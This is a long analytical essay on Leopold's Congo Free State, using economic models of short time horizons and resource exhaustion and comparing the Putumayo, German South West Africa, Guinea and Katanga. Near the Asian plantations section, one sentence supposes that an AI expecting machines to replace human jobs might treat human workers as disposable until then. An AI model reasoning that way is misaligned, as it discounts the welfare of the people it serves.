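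Leopold's defenders kept denying the abuses. The *Congo Debate in Belgian House of Representatives* records a minister saying in February 1905 that people who knew the Congo rejected the attacks on it "with indignation". The Commission of Inquiry was then sailing back to Antwerp, and its report confirmed many of the accusations that October. A decree of June 1906 again expressed the tax in money, at 6 to 24 francs a year for each able-bodied adult, according to the U.S. State Department paper.

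*Surveying the Archives of the Congo Free State* (Harms, 2024) describes how King Leopold II burned the state's administrative records at the palace in the summer of 1908. Those papers would have shown more exactly what he knew. Roes thinks he was probably trying to hide his financial dealings more than the suffering of the Congolese. Many other records survived, including internal reports that criticized the state's practices. These leave little doubt that senior officials knew of the violence, though it is less clear whether they understood how many workers they were losing.

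### Would a single far-sighted owner have behaved better?

The agents stayed only briefly, but a single owner of the whole Congo who planned to keep it would have borne all the losses himself. Leopold came close to this because he was the absolute ruler, and his state owned most of the forest and half of the two main companies. Historians disagree about why this did not restrain him, and their explanations imply different answers about whether a more far-sighted owner would have acted differently.

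Morel blamed the atrocities on the seizure of the land. He argued that as long as Africans owned the forest's produce, Europeans had to buy it from them. Once Leopold declared that it belonged to the state, the villagers had nothing to sell, and only force would make them collect it. Morel thought the atrocities would not stop until the state restored the villagers' rights and allowed free trade. He pointed out that the Société Anonyme du Haut-Congo, a Belgian trading company, had bought produce on fair terms before the decrees of 1891, although he admitted that he knew little about how it behaved later.

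If Morel was right, a far-sighted owner would not have been much better. He might have kept more villagers alive, but without a competing buyer he would still have had no need to pay them properly. The French Congo supports Morel, since France adopted Leopold's land system and got similar results without Leopold. Roes replies that legal ownership doesn't explain how extreme the violence was. The forced cotton growing of the Belgian period, for example, was less brutal.

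Another explanation centers on Leopold's greed. Roes places Hochschild in this tradition, in which the king dominates the story, although Hochschild also wrote about similar abuses and population losses in the French rubber districts. Greed explains why Leopold wanted so much rubber and kept so much of the money, but it does not by itself explain why he let his agents waste the workers who produced it. In the example above, a greedy owner with thirty years ahead of him would choose the moderate quota because it brings in twice as much. Of the explanations, this one most readily allows that a far-sighted owner could do better, even if he were no kinder than Leopold.

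Roes thinks both accounts give too much weight to the king and his laws. He offers seven causes that worked together:

- the conquest itself, which officials justified as bringing civilization
- the demand for revenue
- the weakness of an underfunded state
- African resistance, which officials met with more terror
- existing conflicts and slave-raiding networks, which the state joined and exploited
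- the motives of the individual perpetrators
- racism

On this view, the Free State could extract a great deal from its territory but could not control how its agents did it. A far-sighted owner might have wanted to preserve the villages, but he too would have relied on men he could not watch, in a region where many armed groups already lived by raiding. To protect the villages, he would first have had to build and pay for a proper administration.

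I find this the most convincing of the three, but weakness does not completely excuse Leopold. The state was poor in 1890, but by 1899 it was weak partly because he spent its money elsewhere. Its control was also uneven. Officials in Brussels tracked rubber well enough to demand more of it, but made far less effort to find out who had died.

Racism affected both the owner's calculations and the agents' behavior. Officials who believed that Africans were naturally lazy had little reason to try better pay. They also accepted deaths as necessary for progress, and the courts treated African lives as worth little, punishing crimes against Africans lightly. A man who knows he won't go to prison can hurt people for reasons unrelated to rubber. Roes mentions fear, illness, group pressure and sexual ambitions as such reasons, and the anthropologist Michael Taussig has argued that terror can outgrow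 any economic purpose. Some auxiliaries had prejudices of their own. Islamized people from the east despised the "pagans" they raided, though a victim could occasionally escape this contempt by converting.

Killings that produced no more rubber only deprived the owner of workers. A far-sighted owner with real control over his agents would have had a selfish reason to stop them. But he would have had no such reason to spare one man in a village of 100 if killing him made the other 99 work harder.

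## Short time horizons and the exhaustion of the rubber

The third premise of the dependence argument is that rulers look far enough ahead to take the loss of workers into account. Leopold had more reason to do this than anyone else in the Free State, because he could hope to collect rubber for the rest of his life, while Abir's agents soon went home.

### Roving and stationary bandits

The best-known argument that a selfish ruler who expects to rule for a long time will protect his subjects comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson starts with a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. They taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money, yet most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, who robbed people and moved on.

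Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. People who expect this produce very little, and soon there is little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more by taking only a share each year, since his victims will work if they can keep the rest. They all pay him tax, so he also has a reason to prohibit the "murder or maiming of his subjects". Olson compares this stationary bandit to a rancher who waters and guards his cattle.

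A stationary bandit still acts in his own interest, raising taxes until any further increase would reduce production so much that he collected less. But he keeps people alive and productive, which is more than the weak conclusion of the dependence argument implies.

In Olson's model, a ruler's incentive to spare his subjects depends on how long he expects to rule. He gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield during his rule. If a herd is worth 100 francs and yields 10 francs of tax a year, a ruler who expects to stay for twenty years will leave it alone and collect 200 francs, but one who expects to stay for three would collect only 30, so he takes the herd. A ruler with no reason to think about the future has the same incentives as a roving bandit.

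### Was Leopold a stationary bandit?

Leopold looks like a counterexample to Olson's theory. He had a legal monopoly on force, and his two main concessions were meant to last for decades. By Olson's reasoning, he should have stopped the maiming because it reduced revenue.

In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit much like a profit-maximizer, and offers Stalin and Mao as rulers who don't fit. Leopold fits better because he pursued revenue relentlessly. He wanted it for palaces and for territory on the Nile, as Olson would expect, since he names prestige and larger domains among the things autocrats spend most on.

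Olson's defenders can also say that Leopold's time horizon was much shorter than his legal claim. They can point to three pressures:

- **Debt.** The Belgian loan gave him until 1900 to put the colony's finances in order or lose it.
- **Fear of losing the territory.** Lowes and Montero note that he had to show a continued state presence in the Congo to keep his rights there, which was expensive.
- **A boom that would end.** According to Hochschild, the king demanded ever more wild rubber because he knew the price would fall once plantations in Asia and Latin America matured.

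This defense could easily become circular. If we infer a short horizon whenever a ruler plunders, no plunderer can count against the theory. So we need evidence about Leopold's horizon that doesn't come from the violence.

Leopold's plans for copper are some evidence of his short time horizon. Roes (2011), in *Contested Institutions and the limits to State Power*, writes that Leopold wanted the state to find and exploit the country's minerals itself, and at one point suggested moving some of the richest copper mines in Katanga into his crown domain. His advisers had to explain that mines take years to pay, that the state had little money, and that he was unwilling to tie up his own capital. Roes concludes that Leopold's priorities were always in Belgium and that he wanted quick, large returns from the Congo.

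The defense is therefore reasonable, though debt explains the start of the rubber regime better than its later years. By 1900 the colony was running a surplus, yet the pressure for rubber did not ease.

A longer horizon would not have solved everything, because Leopold also had a narrower stake in the economy than Olson's ruler, who taxes all of it and loses revenue when any part shrinks. If Olson's ruler takes a third of all income, he stops raising taxes when another franc of revenue would cost the country three. Someone with a 1 percent stake has no such reason to stop until the country loses a hundred francs for each one he gains. Leopold's money came mostly from rubber, and he had almost no stake in the villagers' fields beyond the food his posts took. A poor harvest did not reduce his rubber revenue until the gatherers were too hungry to work.

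In Olson's theory, taxpayers can also respond to a higher tax by working less, and this limits the tax. Abir posted sentries in the villages to keep the rubber gatherers from working less.

### When it pays to use up a forest

Even an owner with a permanent and secure claim may profit from destroying what he owns. The mathematician Colin Clark worked out the conditions for this in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973). The result became well known through the case of the blue whale, which reproduces so slowly that whalers could earn more by killing all the whales and investing the money.

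Suppose a forest holds rubber worth *V* francs in profit, and the vines grow by a fraction *g* each year. The owner can take only the new growth and earn *gV* every year. Or he can take all the rubber now and invest the money at an interest rate *r*, which earns *rV* every year. In this simple case, he makes more by exhausting the forest if

*r* > *g*.

The following example uses invented growth rates, but its profit of 8.65 francs a kilo is roughly what the companies made in the late 1890s. A forest contains 1,000 tons of rubber, and its owner can earn 5 percent on his money elsewhere.

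| | Yearly income |
|---|---|
| Take all the rubber now and invest the 8.65 million francs | 432,500 francs |
| Take only the growth, if vines grow 2 percent a year | 173,000 francs |
| Take only the growth, if vines grow 8 percent a year | 692,000 francs |

An owner of slow-growing vines would therefore destroy them even if he planned to live forever.

Leopold's worries would have made exhaustion attractive even if the vines grew fast. Suppose they grow by 8 percent a year, but he expects the profit on each kilo to fall by 5 percent a year and sees a 5 percent chance each year of losing the territory. If he leaves 100 francs' worth of rubber in the forest, he can expect it to be worth

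100 × 1.08 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 97 francs

a year later. If he takes it now, he will have 105. Debt has a similar effect, because a ruler who will lose his colony unless he pays soon values a franc today far above 1.05 francs next year.

Clark's condition has exceptions in both directions. The economist Maureen Cropper shows in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (1988) that a large stock may survive a high interest rate if each extra unit harvested in a year adds less profit than the one before. She also finds that exhaustion can be profitable at a low interest rate if the stock is already close to the minimum it needs to reproduce, because recovery would take so long that the owner gains little by waiting. This assumes that he can still make a profit on what is left.

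Fishing boats often stop before they catch the last fish in a sea, because those fish are too expensive to find. Rising costs restrained the rubber company Abir less. When the vines became scarce, the gatherers had to walk farther, but Abir did not pay them for walking. Its cost per kilo could therefore stay low even as each kilo took more work to find.

### How far people resemble vines

Human populations also grow slowly. Romaniuk assumed that the Congo's population grew by about 1 percent a year after 1925, well below the 5 percent in the example. Clark's condition might therefore seem to imply that a selfish owner should use up the population as well.

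An owner can't collect a person's future work all at once, the way he can strip a vine for its rubber today. A man can work only so many days a year, however badly an agent treats him. An owner who works people to death gains some extra output each year but loses workers.

Suppose a harsh quota raises each man's output by a fraction *e* but causes the village to lose a fraction *d* of its men every year. Under a moderate quota, the number of men stays steady. Over an unlimited future, the harsh quota is more profitable only if

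*r* > *d*/*e*.

In the last section's example, the harsh quota raised output by 50 percent, but the village lost 10 percent of its men each year. That quota would be more profitable for a permanent owner only at an interest rate above 0.10/0.50, or 20 percent. At 5 percent he would choose the moderate quota, so his stake in the men's future work would give them some protection.

But the men's future work is worth money to a rubber company only while there is rubber to gather. If the vines in that example last ten years, a village of 100 men will supply 100,000 kilograms under the moderate quota and 97,698 under the harsh one. If they last nine years, it will supply 90,000 under the moderate quota and 91,887 under the harsh one. So even a single owner who stays for the whole period and ignores interest will choose the harsh quota if he expects the rubber to run out within nine years. Deciding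 to exhaust the forest can therefore remove an owner's reason to spare the people who work in it.

A state has more uses for people than a rubber company does. It also needs porters, farmers and soldiers, and the Congo's rulers later needed miners. Roes explains that Katanga's copper industry had to raise large sums in Europe and make regular payments on its debts, which required steady production. Mine managers and colonial officials therefore began to worry about desertion, accidents and deaths from disease. For a short time, some casual laborers could bargain for good terms because employers were competing for them. This is roughly what Olson's theory predicts when employers make long-term investments. But coercion continued, because the state pressed chiefs to supply workers and seldom examined how they did it.

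Unlike vines, people can also run away, fight back and testify, and all of this helped end the rubber system.

### How the vines ran out

The *Landolphia* vine is easily damaged. Lowes and Montero contrast it with *Funtumia*, a hardier rubber tree that was more common in the French Congo and West Africa. A *Landolphia* vine withered once cut, whereas the bark of a rubber tree can heal after tapping.

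Leopold's state owned the forest, so it was close to the sole owner in Clark's model. But the men who decided how to cut each vine owned no part of the forest and had no claim to next year's rubber.

Harms (1975), in *The end of red rubber*, blames the depletion on how Abir operated. The company's system was designed to increase production constantly, which used up the vines in one area after another. Once these exhausted areas merged, Abir lost control and production collapsed. Output figures for other Congo concession companies suggest much the same happened to them. The La Lulanga company, just downstream, collected only seven tons in 1905.

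The quotas did not fall as the vines disappeared. Suppose a man owes 4 kilograms a fortnight. At first he finds vines half a day from home and taps enough in four days, so the whole trip takes five. A few years later, the nearest good vines are two days away and he needs six days to find and tap enough, so he is gone for ten. The company still gets 4 kilograms for the same handful of beads, so its books show no change even though he has worked twice as long. The loss appears later, when his family has too little to eat or he gives up and flees.

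Van Oost and Henriet's *After Red Rubber* describes the shortage in the Aruwimi district, northeast of the Abir concession. By 1904, vines were hard to find in the Congo's forests, and gatherers stayed away for weeks or even months, living on wild berries, roots, and the young leaves of ferns and palms. Africans working for the Compagnie du Lomami, the main company in the district, called the effect on them *wando wo limolo*, or weight loss caused by the tax.

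Rubber taxes in Aruwimi brought in about 184 tons in 1907 and less than 13 in 1911. Part of this fall came from the gradual abolition of the tax, so the figures overstate how quickly the vines disappeared. But the Compagnie du Lomami also lost money every year from 1907.

Some companies tried to replace the vines. In January 1905, the Isangi company in Aruwimi began planting *Hevea*, the tree that Asian plantations used. By then the shortage had begun, and new trees would take years to yield rubber. Harms notes that the Congo's *Hevea* plantations produced no significant amount of rubber until the 1940s.

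### The Asian plantations

Plantation rubber from Asia began to reach the world market after 1906, and prices fell sharply after 1910. The Asian rubber was good enough to ruin other planters as well as gatherers of wild rubber. In German East Africa, plantations had overtaken wild rubber by 1909, but they grew a different tree and could not compete for long with the *Hevea* grown in Asia.

Buyers who could get rubber from Asian estates no longer needed Congolese villagers to search the forest for it. The prospect of a substitute affects the dependence argument even before the substitute arrives. In the example of the village, the work could end in nine years because the vines have gone or because plantations have made them worthless. An owner who expects either will treat his workers as people whose labor he needs only until then. An AI that expects machines to take over human jobs might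 do the same.

Abir failed because it could no longer get enough rubber, not because of competition from Asia. Rubber sold for 13.50 francs a kilo in Antwerp in about 1906, the year Abir left, up from just over 10 francs in 1898. Asian plantations mattered more afterward, when they made it pointless to let the vines recover and start again.

### What ended the system

Harms argues that reformers did not end Abir's regime, although historians have generally credited British and Belgian reformers with ending that of the concession companies. Attempts at reform had little effect on Abir, and its rubber system had broken down by 1906, when serious debate about the Congo was only beginning in Europe.

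Resistance was part of this breakdown. Scarcity probably helped provoke the attacks on Abir's sentries in 1905, because it made an already harsh quota impossible to meet. The Commission of Inquiry's recent visit may have encouraged people to resist too, in which case the campaign in Europe also contributed to Abir's collapse.

The reform movement had commercial as well as humanitarian roots. Roes traces its beginnings to European traders angry that Leopold had shut them out of the main rubber districts. E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk, became suspicious when he noticed ships arriving in Belgium full of rubber and ivory and leaving full of weapons, according to AM Digital's *Red rubber atrocities in the Congo Free State in Confidential Print Africa*. In March 1904, he founded the Congo Reform Association with Roger Casement and Henry Grattan Guinness. Casement's report led Britain to put pressure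 on Belgium. The Belgian parliament took over the colony on November 15, 1908, according to Lumen Learning's *Administration of the Belgian Congo*.

The exhaustion of the rubber does not easily explain this change of ruler. Some districts still supplied a good deal of rubber in 1907, and a government under no outside pressure could have kept forcing people there to gather it or made them produce something else. The campaign also led to new laws. In 1906 the Free State forbade the companies' African guards to carry firearms and required its own officers to get permission before attacking a village. Belgium's colonial charter of 1908 banned forced labor for private companies. In March 1910 the government began to give up its claim to the forest's produce, zone by zone, and promised to end taxes in kind everywhere by July 1, 1912.

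The two explanations mostly concern different events. Exhaustion and resistance ended Abir's business, while the campaign ended Leopold's rule and made forced rubber collection illegal. But the government had little to lose by the time it abolished the rubber tax. Van Oost and Henriet point out that Belgium stopped the old practices only after wild rubber had almost disappeared and could no longer compete on the world market.

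The new laws did not stop the violence either. In April 1910, Lund, the Aruwimi district commissioner, led a two-week military operation against villages around the post of Lokilo, where people had refused to collect rubber. His forces reportedly killed 167 men, women and children. The operation ended three days before King Albert, Leopold's successor, told an audience at a colonial exhibition in Belgium that the country no longer colonized as it had in the past.

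Private companies also went on using force. The Compagnie du Lomami sent armed parties on "commercial tours" to make villages supply rubber. In March 1908, one of these parties attacked the people of Bolanda, who fought back and killed its European leader. That July, a village guard reported that the company had taken away all the women in his village to work. In September 1911, a government report described villagers near the company's Likaka post shooting arrows at its agents, who used their weapons in return.

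Morel wrote in 1919 that the Belgian takeover had brought "no change whatsoever". The evidence from Aruwimi supports him only in part. The incidents of March and July 1908 happened before the annexation, so they show that Leopold's 1906 reforms had failed but are not evidence about Belgian rule. Van Oost and Henriet also chose cases that had left thick files, so their sample cannot show how common such violence was across the country. The files do indicate that officials had begun to criticize the company's methods and sometimes punish its agents. Even before the annexation, for example, the governor-general responded to the attack on Bolanda by withdrawing the escort permits of the Europeans at the post of the agent involved.

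Still, a state official ordered the massacre at Lokilo well into Belgian rule. Arzel (2018), in *War violence and colonial experiences during World War I*, also challenges the official story that the takeover replaced disorderly violence with moderate, lawful government.

Van Oost and Henriet suggest that the treatment of gatherers may even have worsened in the first years of Belgian rule, because the vines were so scarce. If they are right, the companies did not become more careful with people as rubber became harder to find. A company that was losing money and running out of vines had little future in the district to protect, and it could still sell whatever rubber the villagers brought in that month.

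## Other cases of rulers and employers who needed local workers

The Free State combined a weak administration, agents on commission, vines that died when people cut them, and a boom in rubber prices. It is impossible to tell from one country which of these did the damage. Other employers of the period also depended on local people, but their treatment of them varied widely. On the Putumayo River in the upper Amazon and in German South West Africa, employers and soldiers killed a large share of the local people. Rubber buyers in Upper Guinea mostly paid the gatherers, and the copper company in Katanga went from using chained recruits to providing family housing in less than twenty years.

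### The Putumayo

Peru, Colombia and Ecuador all claimed the forest north of the Putumayo River, but around 1900 none of them governed it. Colombian traders had come in the 1880s to get rubber from the Huitoto, Bora, Andoke and Ocaina peoples. Julio César Arana, a merchant in the Peruvian river port of Iquitos, first supplied these traders and then took over most of their posts, buying some and seizing others. He brought in British investors in 1907, and his firm became the Peruvian Amazon Company.

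In 1909 the London magazine *Truth* published Walter Hardenburg's accounts of murder and torture by the company's men. Hardenburg was a young American whom the company had held prisoner. The company had hired nearly 200 overseers from Barbados, who were British subjects, so the British government had grounds to investigate. In 1910 it sent Roger Casement, by then consul-general in Rio de Janeiro. He spent seven weeks at the rubber stations and took statements from thirty of the Barbadians.

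Casement found a system much like Abir's. Each gatherer owed a set weight of rubber. By one account that Casement accepted, a man who saw the scale's needle stop short of that weight would lie face down and wait for the whip. When a small boy brought in too little, overseers whipped his mother in front of him to make him work harder. The company raised Indigenous boys as armed guards and set them over peoples they had no ties to. Managers locked people in stocks, sometimes until they starved. Casement saw more than 1,600 Indigenous people on his journey and estimated that up to nine in ten had scars from flogging.

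The gatherers received goods worth about 5 pence for each pound of rubber, which sold in London for 46 pence, according to the anthropologist Michael Taussig in *Cultura del terror*, the Spanish translation of *Culture of Terror—Space of Death* (1984). West African gatherers got 24 to 30 pence a pound for rubber of similar quality.

Rival traders on the Putumayo competed for workers by stealing them from each other. In Domar's model, competition for workers should have raised their incomes, but competition helps workers only if they can choose whom to work for. Casement reported that each trader spoke of "my Indians" and treated luring them away as a capital offense. Raids led to counter-raids, and the traders often neglected the rubber altogether.

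Nobody counted the dead, but Taussig estimates that the population fell by about 30,000 in the twelve years from 1900, through torture, disease and possibly flight. The region produced a little over 4,000 tons of rubber in that time, or roughly 133 kilograms for each person lost. A man on Abir's quota gathered that much in about fifteen months, so an owner would have got more rubber by keeping such a man alive for even two years. The earlier population is uncertain, though. Arana claimed 40,000 Indigenous laborers in the company's prospectus, but he was looking for investors and had reason to exaggerate.

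#### Casement's explanation and Taussig's

Casement thought the company forced people to work, and tortured them to keep them working, because labor was scarce. He reasoned that the forest had plenty of rubber but too few people to gather it, and that the company could not afford wages that would attract free workers because the rubber was of poor quality and the region was remote.

Taussig considers this incomplete. People were not scarce on the Putumayo, but they were unwilling to work steadily for goods they hardly needed. He retells a missionary's story about a rubber gatherer who refused every item the company offered because he already had everything. When the manager insisted, the man asked for a black dog, and the manager said there were none. The gatherer replied that he brought rubber when the manager asked for it, so the manager had to provide a black dog when asked for one. Hardenburg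 heard that people who turned down the company's goods risked being flogged to death.

Taussig mainly objects that the managers destroyed the workforce that Casement thought they were trying to control. Some stations lost thousands of pounds, and their managers were in debt despite high commissions. Casement himself wrote that these men had forgotten about rubber and preyed on the people around them. They also wasted labor. At the Atenas station, villagers had cleared about 200 acres of forest without pay, but the company grew food on barely one acre and brought in supplies from thousands of miles away.

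In Taussig's view, terror had become an end in itself. The company spread stories about savage cannibals to keep outsiders away, but its own staff came to fear the people they ruled and then committed the kind of savagery they imagined in them. A Colombian trader, Crisóstomo Hernández, had a whole group of Huitoto beheaded, including infants, after hearing that they ate human flesh. When a British parliamentary committee asked Arana in 1913 what he had meant by saying that the local people were cannibals and resisted civilization, he answered that they would not trade with whites.

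Dinan (2022), in *Violence and Desire in the Tropics*, objects that Taussig separates the terror too sharply from the business. On this view, even killings that brought in no rubber served the company, because they broke up the families and villages in which people could have lived without the company. This may be true of the raids, but if burning a captive alive counts as useful because it destroys social ties, so does almost any atrocity.

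A stronger objection is that a few armed men used terror to control a much larger population. Dinan cites the historian Trevor Burnard, who explains an eighteenth-century Jamaican slaveholder's cruelty this way. Traders on the Putumayo were in real danger too, as Indigenous fighters had killed several prominent ones, including Arana's brother-in-law.

The way the company paid its managers explains some of the waste. A manager on commission could earn money even while his station lost money for the shareholders, and when he had emptied one village he could raid another. He may not have expected the business to last, since an Iquitos newspaper predicted that the rubber trees would be gone within four years. Casement wrote that most of the traders wanted to get rich quickly and leave, which made them what Olson calls roving bandits.

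None of this explains why managers shot people for fun when they were drunk. But most of the daily violence had a purpose. Casement wrote that in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred, overseers used the whip "to make the Indian bring in more rubber" or to keep him afraid of the local agent. Taussig's argument explains the massacres better than the floggings.

It also relies on stories, as Taussig admits. Most accounts of the worst acts came from people who had taken part in them or heard about them. He treats these stories as part of how the terror worked. Páramo Bonilla, in *Un monstruo absoluto*, disputes some of Taussig's claims and traces how Armando Normand, the manager of the Matanzas station, became a legendary figure of evil on the frontier.

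Taussig cites people with long experience of the region who said that employers in other parts of the Putumayo had to treat Indigenous workers with consideration, because labor was scarce and anyone could live off the forest. If they were right, the same scarcity led to opposite results on the same river. Arana's managers had the rifles and guards to keep people from leaving, and employers elsewhere may not have had them.

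### German South West Africa

In January 1904 the Herero, cattle herders in what is now central Namibia, rose against German rule after years of losing land and cattle to settlers and traders. They killed more than a hundred Germans, nearly all of them men, and some people in the colony and in Germany demanded that the army wipe out the Herero.

The governor, Theodor Leutwein, objected in a letter to the Colonial Department in Berlin on February 23. He doubted that anyone could easily exterminate 60,000 or 70,000 people. He also thought exterminating the Herero would be a serious economic mistake, because the colony needed them to raise cattle and, above all, as laborers. He wrote that it would be enough if they were "politically dead."

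Leutwein argued that the Herero should be kept alive because the colony needed their labor, but he wanted them to have no land or power of their own.

Berlin thought he was fighting the war too slowly and gave the command to General Lothar von Trotha, who arrived in June. After a battle at the Waterberg plateau on August 11, the Herero fled east into the Omaheke, a dry region where thousands died of thirst. Trotha's troops pursued them and then cut off their way back to water. On October 2 he proclaimed that his soldiers would shoot every Herero found within German borders, armed or not, and would no longer take in women and children but drive them back or fire on them. He also ordered his troops to shoot over the heads of women and children to make them run, which in practice meant running back into the desert.

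Two days after the proclamation, Trotha wrote to Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the general staff, that Leutwein and others with long colonial experience wanted to negotiate because they saw the Herero as labor the colony would need. Trotha rejected this view and believed that the Herero had to be destroyed as a nation.

The third premise of the dependence argument plainly fails here. The settlers would lose their workers, but Trotha had no farm and would go home after the war. He also believed he was fighting a race war that could end only in the destruction of one side, so he might have given the same order even if he had owned farms in the colony.

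Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow asked the Kaiser in late November to withdraw the order. He argued that it was un-Christian, that the army could not carry it out, that it would hurt the colony's economy, and that it would damage Germany's reputation. The Kaiser agreed in December. The need for workers, along with the three other reasons, helped to stop the killing, but this came four months after the flight into the desert began.

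#### The labor camps

The army then gathered the surviving Herero, including women and children, in camps and put them to work. It later did the same with the Nama, a people in the south who had also rebelled. Prisoners built railways, unloaded ships and worked for private firms, which hired them from the army by the month.

By the army's own count, 7,682 of roughly 17,000 prisoners (about 45 percent) died between October 1904 and March 1907. On the railway inland from the southern port of Lüderitz, 1,359 of 2,014 prisoners died in a year and a half. They died mostly of hunger, cold, disease and overwork, while the colony was short of labor.

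Leutwein had expected the demand for labor to keep the Herero alive, but the army's camps gave employers little reason to look after them. A contractor paid nothing to acquire a prisoner and could ask for another if the man died, so he lost only the rest of the month's work. The army also wanted the prisoners' labor, but they were enemies it had recently tried to kill. Those who controlled the prisoners' food and blankets did not have to pay when one died.

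The census of 1911 counted about 15,000 Herero. If Leutwein's figure for 1904 was right, the population had fallen by 75 to 79 percent, though some people had escaped to British territory and estimates of the earlier population vary widely. The settlers ran short of workers, as Leutwein had predicted. In 1907 the government barred Africans from owning land or cattle without permission, which left most of them no way to live except by working for Germans. Employers also recruited men from Ovamboland in the far north and from the Cape.

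### Buying rubber in Upper Guinea

Wild rubber could also reach the market through ordinary trade. In Upper Guinea, the inland part of the French colony of Guinea, people began selling it in the 1880s. Until 1901, local collectors and Muslim traders dominated the business and sent most of the rubber to Freetown, a port in British Sierra Leone. Foreign merchant houses then moved into the long-distance trade, and the colonial government helped them redirect that trade to Conakry, the colony's own port.

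According to Webguine, a reference site on the country, rubber made up an average of 73 percent of Guinea's exports by value between 1892 and 1913, and rubber exports peaked at 1,700 to 2,100 tons a year in 1909–12. The Free State exported more rubber in its best years, but it was nearly ten times the size of Guinea. The work was hard in both places, with long hours of searching and tapping.

The gatherers could sell to more than one buyer, which put them in a very different position. Suppose a trader can resell a pound of rubber for 40 pence after paying for transport. If he is the only buyer and has armed guards, he may get it for 5 pence. If three traders come to the same market, an offer of 5 loses to an offer of 6, and the bidding can continue until the price is close to 40. The West African prices Taussig gives, 24 to 30 pence, look more like the result of bidding than of force, though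 they may not hold for Upper Guinea.

The French government had less control over this trade than Leopold had over his. If it had demanded rubber at gunpoint in the 1890s, the traders could have kept carrying much of the crop to Freetown, and the government would have been fighting an established commercial network as well as the villagers. It instead raised revenue through taxes and high customs duties. A tax that must be paid in money also pushes people to work, but they can choose what work to do and whom to sell to.

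Slavery was still widespread in and around Guinea in the 1890s, so some of the people who gathered and carried rubber were probably slaves, and a good price would have gone to their owners. Rubber supplies also ran down in free-trade areas. Harms notes that the causes differed from those in concession areas, but the boom was over across Africa by 1913.

Rubber gatherers on the Gold Coast, now Ghana, did keep some of the profits. They invested savings from rubber tapping in cocoa farms, especially in Asante.

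France used Leopold's methods elsewhere, so French national character can't explain why Guinea was different. The Mpoko company held a concession near Bangui, in the part of the French Congo that is now the Central African Republic. Following Leopold's model, it used armed guards to make villagers bring in rubber, and a French inquiry attributed hundreds of killings to its staff. Roes points out that governments short of cash across the region, including the Portuguese in Mozambique, turned to concession companies to save money. The French Congo had few established traders to compete with such a company. Mpoko is weak as independent evidence because the French had borrowed the system from the neighboring Congo Free State, but together with Guinea it shows that one colonial power obtained rubber in two very different ways.

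The Brazilian Amazon produced far more rubber than either. Fernandes (2009), in *Institutions, Geography and Market Power*, uses game theory to work out when estate owners and tappers could have produced rubber without exploitation, and concludes that the industry did not need violence or coercion. Rubber manufacturers kept buying even when prices rose, so rising prices alone could draw people into the work. The model can refute the claim that rubber production required coercion, but it does not prove that Brazilian tappers were well treated.

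The rubber boom helped gatherers who could choose their buyer and hurt those in the Congo and on the Putumayo who could not refuse to work, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts.

### The copper mines of Katanga

Katanga is the best case for the dependence argument because a mining company there that had treated workers as expendable began to invest in them. The Union Minière du Haut Katanga, founded in 1906, was producing copper by 1912, and the colonial state held a majority stake. Juif and Frankema (2016), in *From coercion to compensation*, used the company's annual labor reports and other records to trace what happened to the miners.

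The company needed 10,000 to 20,000 men in a thinly populated region of farmers who did not want to work underground or in open pits. People were suspicious of European companies after the rubber years, and anyone living near the mines could earn money by selling food to them instead.

#### Recruiting by force

In 1910 the government helped set up a recruiting agency. Officials agreed with chiefs how many men each village should supply. According to the historian David Northrup, a recruiter arrived with soldiers or company police and asked for about twice as many men as the mines needed, because half of them usually ran away. The chief chose men he disliked or feared, or who could not resist, and received ten francs for each. The men then traveled in chains to the district headquarters.

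Many of those who reached the mines died. Between 1913 and 1917, the yearly death rate was 70 to 140 per 1,000 workers. If a man had stayed for three years at those rates, his chance of dying would have been

1 − 0.93³ ≈ 20 percent at the lower rate, and 1 − 0.86³ ≈ 36 percent at the higher.

Most men did not stay that long. They worked by the "ticket," which covered 30 shifts, and usually left after six tickets, or about seven months. A typical worker therefore had a 4 to 8 percent chance of dying before he would have left. The company had to replace him within months whether he lived or died, so his death cost it little.

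It could replace him because it could also recruit workers across the border in Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia. In 1920–22, 57 percent of its workers came from outside the Congo. Juif and Frankema find that pay in the early 1920s would buy a family only one to two times the bare minimum of food, fuel and clothing, even assuming, generously, that a man worked 312 days a year.

#### What changed after 1925

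In 1925 Northern Rhodesia permanently limited recruiting because it wanted the men for its own new mines. The Katanga company then had to find most of its workers inside the Congo, often far from its mines, and compete with the Rhodesian mines for the rest.

The company responded by trying to keep the men it had. Three-year contracts became compulsory in 1927, and by 1931 they covered 98 percent of the workforce. It encouraged men to bring their wives, advanced money for bride prices and paid a bonus for every baby. It gave mothers milk and sugar at its clinics and fed children three meals a day at school. It also trained Congolese workers for more skilled jobs.

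| | Early 1920s | Around 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers who were married | 15% (1924) | 41% (1930) |
| Births per 1,000 inhabitants | 20 (1926) | 47 (1930) |
| Workers who came without a recruiter | 26% (1920–25) | 45% (1926–30) |
| Desertions, as a share of the workforce | 7.7% (1920–25) | about 5% (1926–30) |
| Real wages (1926 = 100) | 93 (1921) | 189 (1931) |

Longer contracts gave the company more reason to spend money on keeping its workers alive and on the job. Suppose it costs 600 francs to recruit a man. If he stays six months, recruiting costs 1,200 francs for each year of work. If he stays three years, it costs 200. The company therefore gains if it can keep him that long by spending less than 1,000 francs a year on food, doctors and family housing. If recruiting a man cost only 60 francs, the same improvement would be worth only 100 francs a year. These figures are invented,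 but they show why the company's spending depended on the cost of replacing a worker.

Juif and Frankema therefore give more weight to the loss of Rhodesian labor than to the deaths. Mortality had been appalling ten years earlier without causing a change on this scale. The fall of the Congolese franc between 1920 and 1925 also played a part. The company paid Rhodesian and white workers in sterling, so it became worthwhile to train Congolese workers, who earned francs. Some improvements also came before the border quota. By 1925 the company was already giving a married worker with two children daily rations of about 10,000 calories, compared with the 5,800 that the economists count as bare subsistence for such a family.

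#### The coercion that remained

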